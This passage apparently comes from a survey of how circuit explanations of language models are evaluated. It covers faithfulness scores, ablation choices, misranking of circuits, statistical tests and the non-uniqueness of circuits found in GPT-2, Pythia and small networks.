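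That isn't enough by itself. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the new model adds up three components:

A = 3x, B = x, C = 2 − x.

Only A is supposed to be in the circuit. If we replace A's value with its value for another input y, the output is 3y + 2, which matches the program. But B and C also depend on the input, and replacing either one alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes and trained their main 16 models until each model passed both checks on every validation input.

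This allows B and C to remain as constants, such as 0.5 and 1.5. As with the token positions in section 3, only zero ablation removes such constants. The output did change when Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated components outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find the circuits in these models won't find them in large language models either. This may be too strong. Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench, while EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC. They found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models were perfect. If so, EAP failed because of how the models were made. Success on InterpBench doesn't easily carry over to language models either, since each InterpBench model is tiny and performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components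 for many tasks.

Models whose circuits are known are more useful for testing scores. If a score ranks a damaged circuit above the true one, either the score or the way it was applied is wrong, even if the model is artificial.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a faithfulness score can pick the better of two circuits. It used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with published circuits in ordinary trained models: IOI, greater-than, docstrings, and predicting the letters of an acronym.

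They first made candidates by editing the known or published circuit for each task, which they call the reference. Each edit removed some of the reference's edges (or heads, for the acronyms task) and added the same number from outside it, so all candidates are the same size. The smallest edits replaced one component and the largest replaced 75% of the circuit. Matching the sizes matters because a larger circuit could preserve more behaviour just by containing more of the model.

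They then measured two things for every circuit:

- F, the validation score, is the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- Q, the held-out score, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's answers, including its mistakes. For greater-than, it is the percentage of completions that give a later year.

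Q always used resampling, with values from three other prompts for each test prompt. F was computed separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

The misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits are below. The numbers in parentheses are the average difference in Q, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

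| Task | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so with zero ablation, F was no better than chance at picking the greater-than circuit with the higher Q. On the InterpBench tasks, the misranking rates with resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%.

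Geng and colleagues next compared circuits that search methods had found. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the edges) 30 times each per task, and took circuits of the same size as the reference. On the four tasks in ordinary models, F misranked these shares of the pairs found by the same method:

| Method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
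|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates with resampling are higher than for edited circuits, but the differences in Q are mostly tiny. The median difference among these 959 misranked pairs was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs differed by five points or more. For IOI, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is two answers. On greater-than, the EAP-IG circuits had an average Q of 99.7%, or about one wrong answer in 300, yet they account for 100 of the 959 misrankings. Another set of test prompts could easily reverse the order of such close circuits. The 13.2% to 24.4% range therefore probably overstates how often researchers using F would choose a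 circuit that is really worse.

Chance can't explain the misrankings of edited circuits under zero ablation. In the ordinary models, the median difference in these misrankings was 14 points, and about two thirds had a difference of at least five points.

### Is the held-out score any better?

Calling these cases misrankings assumes that Q is right when it disagrees with F. But Q is also measured with the signals outside the circuit replaced, so neither score shows how the circuit's components behave in the intact model. When F also uses resampling, as Q does, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare whole distributions (F) or top answers (Q).

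An intact model might give "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49, while one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. Q is higher for the second circuit, which ranks the right answer, "Mary", first. But the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.0008 compared with 0.80 for the second.

When F uses zero or mean ablation instead, the two scores also involve different ablations, which can test different things, as section 3 explained. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than shows that researchers shouldn't expect a circuit chosen with zero ablation to do well under resampling. It doesn't show that F scored the circuit incorrectly under zero ablation.

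Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions and matching answers can produce different rankings. They treat Q as a minimum requirement, reasoning that a correct circuit should at least reproduce the model's answers on new prompts. To show that Q detects damage, they report that it falls as they replace more of the reference circuit's edges. For IOI, Q was 99% for the published circuit, 66% on average with a fifth of the edges replaced, and 48% with three quarters replaced. Other scores didn't solve the problem either. With resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of the pairs of discovered circuits in the ordinary models, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. They also concede that a circuit can match the answers without recovering the mechanism, so they claim a failure "relative to behavior, not mechanism identity".

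The InterpBench references are useful for this question because they are correct by construction. The researchers compared them with edited copies 1,769 times for each type of ablation. With resampling, F and Q disagreed in only 50 comparisons, and the difference in Q was always less than five points. With zero ablation, they disagreed in 539, and the difference in Q was at least five points in 364 of those. Every reference had a Q of at least 97.3%, so no copy could have a Q five points higher. F therefore scored a damaged copy above the true circuit in all 364 cases.

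This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a faithfulness score can pick the wrong circuit. But zero ablation also removes the constants that InterpBench models can keep outside their circuits, which may cause some of these failures. For resampling, the usual choice in this kind of work, the references are mostly reassuring.

They also show that Q doesn't single out the true mechanism even when there is one. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the true circuit, and on the tenth both scored 100%. One possible reason is that the reference circuits contain many edges that hardly matter. To reproduce how an InterpBench circuit runs, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each component in it, which turned 30 listed edges into 587 for one task. A rival circuit of the same size could contain all the important edges and replace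 the others with edges from elsewhere in the model.

### Putting the original signals back

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally during a test, but the test replaces some of their inputs with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. These replacements may disrupt one circuit more than another, and the less disrupted circuit gets the higher score even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

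To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and that F misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Some pairs contained two discovered circuits, and others contained a discovered circuit and the reference. The researchers then restored the intact model's signals on some edges outside the circuits and computed F again. They picked these edges at random in groups, each containing the excluded inputs to one component, and tried up to 50 selections per pair.

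In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, a selection at the smallest setting was enough. The median such selection restored the inputs to one component, a total of 17 edges.

The check on new prompts shows that these reversals are not flukes of particular prompts. It is weaker evidence that restoring the signals makes F more accurate, because a search with up to 50 attempts may be able to reverse almost any close ranking, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same search to pairs that F ranked correctly. If the search reversed most of those rankings, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, not that the original signals correct them. The researchers do not propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may perform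 computation that the circuit can't perform alone.

### Testing a circuit against chance

Ranking two circuits doesn't show whether either is good enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests. They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that people had found in trained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

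The equivalence test compares the circuit and the full model on each prompt. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. Shi and colleagues reject equivalence if the circuit's share of wins is clearly outside 40–60%. The share was 24% for IOI, 10% for docstrings, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction, so all four circuits failed.

This test counts wins but ignores their size. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail. The Tracr circuits match their models exactly, so neither ever wins and the test can't be applied, but Shi and colleagues count this as a pass.

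The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score. Shi and colleagues measured the statistical dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. They found a significant relation for IOI, greater-than and docstrings, so these circuits leave out something relevant. They found no significant relation for induction or the Tracr circuits.

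A pass means only that the test detected no relation. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure, and the induction data had only 40 text sequences.

The minimality test looks for edges that do nothing. To estimate how much removing such an edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the change from removing it isn't clearly larger than 90% of the recorded changes.

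| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main text but fails it in an appendix, where fewer than half of its edges matter more than random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits fail by a wide margin. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of the IOI circuit's, has little effect on faithfulness.

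The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random subgraphs. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. So they have captured something real, though they fall well short of the ideal that the compiled circuits meet.

Replacing just the IOI or greater-than circuit with values from corrupted prompts disturbed the output more than replacing the entire model. This result fits Geng and colleagues' account of context distortion. A fully replaced model processes the corrupted prompt, but when only the circuit is replaced, later components receive a mixture of signals from two prompts, which may push the output further off. Shi and colleagues did not see this pattern with zero ablation, and conclude that removing a circuit is not a sufficient test of its quality.

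### Bounds for a score that researchers keep checking

Shi and colleagues' tests assume that researchers fix the experiment in advance. But researchers often look at a score after 100 prompts, run some more, and stop when the result seems convincing. Each look is another chance to be misled, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The score must lie between 0 and 1, and the researcher must state which prompts and interventions it averages over. The simplest version puts this margin on either side of the average after n tests:

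√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δₙ sum to δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true average is at most 5%. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070. It would be 0.030 for a researcher who had committed to 2,000 tests and looked only once.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the gambler has

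(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where each stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler gets that far. After 2,000 tests on IOI circuits, the margin was about 0.005.

Asiaee scored circuits of 3 to 13 heads by running GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt and restoring those heads' values from the clean one. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 tests to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. For a circuit of 3 name mover heads, the betting method needed 110 tests to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 and 840 to establish at least 0.95.

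That last result is precise but not very informative about the mechanism. The test uses denoising, so three late heads, like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, can restore the answer even if the circuit is incomplete. The score is also capped at 1, which hides overshooting. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation and not identification, so it can establish how high a score is but not whether the score measures the right thing.

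Measured agreement also depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then tested whether the smaller network responded like the original when units took their values from another image. When each unit's value was replaced with probability 0.1, the network produced by the best of four shrinking methods agreed with the original 99% of the time. At probability 0.5, it agreed 69% of the time.

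Asiaee's method can also compare two explanations by running both on the same prompts and interventions and tracking the difference between their scores. In one comparison, two ways of shrinking the digit network differed by 0.033. The simple margin of 0.067 was too wide to tell them apart, but the betting margin of 0.016 was narrow enough. A similar comparison using the answers behind Q could separate Geng and colleagues' real misrankings from pairs of circuits that differ by only two answers in 300.

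## Different subgraphs for the same behaviour

As the InterpBench results showed, more than one circuit can earn the same high score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability ever single out one explanation. They call an explanation of a behaviour identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard of validity. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. They call two explanations incompatible if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

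### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to list, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors.

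They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each subgraph as logic gates. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so each reading needs a cut-off above which the neuron counts as 1, and changing the cut-off can change the gate. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron works as a NAND gate with a cut-off of about 0 (it is 1 unless both inputs are 1) and as a NOR gate with a cut-off of 0.32 (it is 1 only if both inputs are 0). Either gate can be part of a consistent account of how the whole network computes XOR. The 85 subgraphs had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

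The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. Researchers test a candidate by patching those neurons and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. So several explanations can pass even interventions on intermediate steps, which test more than behavioural faithfulness.

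These explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. The NAND and NOR readings accurately describe the same neuron at two different cut-offs. Also, a subgraph counted as a perfect circuit if it made no errors, so adding a useless connection to one perfect circuit produced another. A test for minimality would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one in their experiments.

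Widening the network's two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, so it might have fewer alternatives for each one, but this isn't guaranteed. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

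Having several explanations for the same behaviour may be acceptable if the purpose is only to predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different basic entities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations is less acceptable for someone who wants to know which computation produced a particular output.

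### Nearly separate subgraphs in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative subgraphs in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They trained subgraphs to perform the task with everything else set to zero, as in DiscoGP, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier result. Two of the subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1% by the measure from section 4. Over 20 runs, the average accuracy was 99.6%, and 11 edges appeared in every subgraph. Without the penalty, subgraphs trained from different random starting points still had only 20 edges in common.

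Fewer alternative circuits seem to qualify when a circuit must match the model's whole output distribution rather than just give the right name. Chen and colleagues also ran edge pruning several times with different random seeds. The two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when training rewarded the right answer, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the whole distribution.

Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that the different subgraphs are all present and active when the model runs normally. Removing either of the two subgraphs reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below guessing. If they were independent routes, like paths A and B in the opening section, removing one would leave nearly all of the other to do the task. Perhaps the few shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges interfere with each other once so many are gone. The training also rewarded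 subgraphs whose removal breaks the behaviour.

The smallest subgraph they found has three edges and picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the hand-found circuit's negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". In this subgraph, the head receives no signal that directs its attention, so it presumably attends to all the earlier words equally. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. This method would work for the task, but the head does not behave this way in the intact model.

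### Circuits for rare and common words

Two searches may return different subgraphs because the model uses different mechanisms, or because many edges would serve equally well and each search happened to keep different ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases with a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

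They sorted words by frequency in Pythia's training data and chose four bands, matched for word length. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to word frequency. For each band and the control, they took three separate samples of words and ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Every circuit beat 100 random subgraphs of the same size. With a circuit removed, the model answered at most one of 225 test prompts correctly.

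The next table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how well they carried over to other bands. The last two columns give the rise in accuracy from adding edges from one band's circuit to the edges that all five conditions share.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
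| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Word frequency had a small effect on which edges ACDC selected. Drawing new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit nearly as much as switching to a different band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands almost as much as on their own, while an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028.

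Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as ones found in a single band. However, the gains match the whole difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the complete circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that single-band edges add very little. The test may therefore have added all of the circuit's remaining edges. If so, it is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of single-band edges.

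In the four models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the complete circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since those edges recovered only 14% in the 1.4B model. So the circuits share a core, but a single run of ACDC doesn't show which edges belong to it. The core contains many previous token and induction heads, which are known to perform this kind of copying.

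A replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits kept 94–99% of their own-band gain when applied to other bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

The circuits are not quite interchangeable, however. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits found with the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. The gains in the table are also slightly higher, by 0.016 to 0.029, when a circuit is tested on its own band. They suspect that resampling causes this advantage, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation leaves the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare.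 Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger (0.05 to 0.07) but not statistically significant.

They also intervened on the complete model, replacing its internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another band. Models with at least 160 million parameters then gave the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Swapping states within a band worked equally well. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the target. The results are therefore good evidence that the answer has the same format in every band, but weaker evidence that the model finds it in the same way.

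### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

A test of a circuit has to specify which signals to preserve. Suppose a head has edges to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges. Edge-level evaluation preserves the head's signal on that edge and replaces it on the other 49. Source-level evaluation preserves the signal on all 50, because the head has at least one edge in the circuit.

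Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges shared by all five conditions. Source-level evaluation gave higher accuracy in every model, by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 in the 1.4B model. In the 1.4B model, it made a circuit that fails on its own look nearly perfect, with accuracy of about 97% instead of 12%.

The 85 points come from a deliberately incomplete circuit, which additional signals can improve the most. A complete circuit for the same model averages 88% accuracy at edge level, so it could gain at most 12 points. Miller and colleagues' rescoring of the IOI circuit also showed that extra edges don't always raise a score. Still, source-level evaluation tests a larger subgraph than the one the search selected, and it can hide differences between two circuits that contain the same components.

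### Would these tests notice a different mechanism?

Finding no difference between bands means little if the tests can't detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule to apply. One rule is to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

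Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse, so these six clearly had two mechanisms. ACDC's circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

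So the method can detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but it might miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and appear to share a mechanism. Position-specific gradient scores did show small differences of this kind, but nobody has tested whether they affect the output.

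### One task, 15,840 sets of choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept to the IOI task in GPT-2 small and changed the method of analysis rather than the words in the prompts. The study is about using circuits as documentation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to describe their systems' general logic. A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst, using the same software, would report a different one.

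Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment and took every setting from published work. The settings cover the edge-scoring method, the type of ablation, the way prompts are corrupted, the performance measure, the rule for setting the size threshold, the version of the prompts and the sample of prompts. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

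The flip rate is the probability that two combinations of settings lead to different claims. If three of five analyses point to early layers and two to late ones, six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the circuits, and "late layers, sparse" for 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a claim should be considered fit for filing only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, with a threshold of 80% in the most lenient version of the rule.

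The two most common claims may be compatible, although Mahale calls them contradictory. The IOI circuit found by hand has early-layer heads that detect the repeated name and late-layer heads that copy the answer, so a small circuit could contain just the late part of a larger one. Either claim would still mislead anyone who read it as a description of the whole mechanism.

### The effect of circuit size

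The circuits in Mahale's study range from 10 to 10,000 edges, which affects nearly all the headline figures. The median overlap is 4%, but two circuits of such different sizes have little overlap even if the larger contains the smaller. For example, a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge one gives an overlap of 0.1%. The reported numbers of circuits at each size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so the overlap can't exceed 4%. The low median is therefore not evidence that the circuits use different parts of the model.

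Mahale's fairest comparison removes size from the claim and compares only circuits of equal size. The flip rate is then 27.1%, so analysts would still disagree fairly often about which layers matter most. This average includes circuits with 5,000 edges or more, which make up over a third of the total and all get the same claim. At each smaller size, the flip rate is between 34% and 58%.

Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. But when Mahale generated random circuits with the same mix of sizes as the discovered ones, their flip rate was 67.7%, which makes the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP, so it always produces the same claim. The searches are more consistent than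 chance, but not consistent enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same claim.

The rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected 52.3% of the combinations, and it rejected some performance measures far more often than others.

| Performance measure | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed. Each measure was meant to account for a quarter of the results, but comprehensiveness accounted for 52%. Many of the surviving circuits therefore passed a test of whether the model's performance depends on them, without showing that they can do the task. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main experiment and kept the rule. The 73.2% is still an average over this uneven set, so a different mix of measures could change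 it.

No single setting accounts for all of the disagreement. Fixing the performance measure reduces the flip rate to 59.4%, but fixing any other setting leaves it above 70%. The choice of sampled prompts makes almost no difference.

### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out the same computation. Mahale concludes that the circuits in the GPT-2 study are functionally uncorrelated. He or she uses this to answer the objection that a search just picks among equivalent subgraphs.

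The evidence for "uncorrelated" is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each prompt, Mahale recorded whether each circuit was right or wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, and kappa was 0.015.

But kappa can be zero for two circuits that usually give the same answer. Suppose each is right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 90.25% of prompts and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Circuits of that accuracy would agree equally often by chance, so kappa is 0, which here means only that their mistakes coincide no more often than chance predicts.

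The Pythia circuits have low kappas too. In the models above 70 million parameters, pairs agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was close to zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The two studies therefore disagree much less on this measure than their conclusions suggest. They differ more in how often the circuits gave the right answer. At Mahale's smallest size, 10 edges, accuracy averaged 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names. A third of the surviving circuits are that small. Two circuits with chance accuracy will look unrelated because neither performs the task, so their low agreement doesn't show whether the model has several mechanisms.

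Several differences in design could contribute:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What changes | Word frequency and sampled words | Mostly the method of analysis |
| Search | ACDC, with one threshold per model | Gradient-based scores |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, above 70M | 51% to 95% on average, depending on size |
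| Main comparison | Accuracy on other bands | Claims about layers and size |

The accuracy requirement probably matters most. Chen and colleagues used the same model and task as Mahale but trained their subgraphs to give the right answer. Two subgraphs that are right on every prompt also agree on every prompt, so subgraphs selected for accuracy on IOI can behave alike even with an overlap of 4.1%.

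The search method may also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to build circuits of the same size as ACDC's, but in the four larger models the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because the highest-scoring edges may not connect, the problem described in section 4. Mahale's searches are all gradient-based, like EAP-IG.

One could check this by comparing answers and claims again using only Mahale's circuits of similar size and high accuracy. If the claims still differed while the answers agreed, the results would closely resemble those for Pythia. Even then, the original 73.2% would be relevant to documentation, because an analyst who follows a published procedure without checking accuracy could report one of the circuits that don't work.

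### Alternatives within a group of neurons

Measures of overlap and transfer compare the results of separate searches. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) instead asks how much of one selected group of neurons is necessary. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba".

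Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it requires finding the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and patched in their values from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

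Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer contained between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure, that is, when the logit difference between its final and intermediate answers was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at the results for one of the models and describes the analysis as exploratory. The questions also differ in ways other than confidence.

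Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and 12 neurons provide two separate groups of five. If it starts at 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, so any two successful groups must share some. Only the starting difference has changed, not what the neurons do. The real effects were unequal but roughly additive, so this probably explains much of the result, and the disjoint subsets needn't correspond to separate mechanisms.

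Another experiment shows why it isn't enough for selected neurons to have a larger effect than random ones. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, so zero ablation had removed a background signal that the answer relied on, and there was no sign that this signal carried information about the particular city.

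The neurons in the two-step questions were more specific, but not entirely so. Patching in their values from a different two-step question still typically removed roughly 85–90% of the logit difference. Much of the original effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, which many different sets of neurons could do, rather than from supplying the intermediate answer.

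## Pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers, and adversarial ablation

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in its vector). A circuit search must then choose among an enormous number of subgraphs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model itself simpler by training transformers in which most weights are zero.

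### Training with few weights, then pruning

The weight-sparse transformers are small models in the style of GPT-2, trained on Python code. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The number of weights kept falls during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

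The nodes are much smaller than the heads and MLP blocks of the IOI circuit. Each is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues train a mask that keeps or removes each node, while the model's weights stay fixed. A removed node keeps its average activation over the training text. The mask minimises

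task loss + λ × number of nodes kept,

where λ sets how strongly to favour small circuits. The task loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86. After pruning, they also rescale and shift the circuit's logits to reduce the loss, and say it is unclear whether this is principled.

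They did this for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. Circuits from a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

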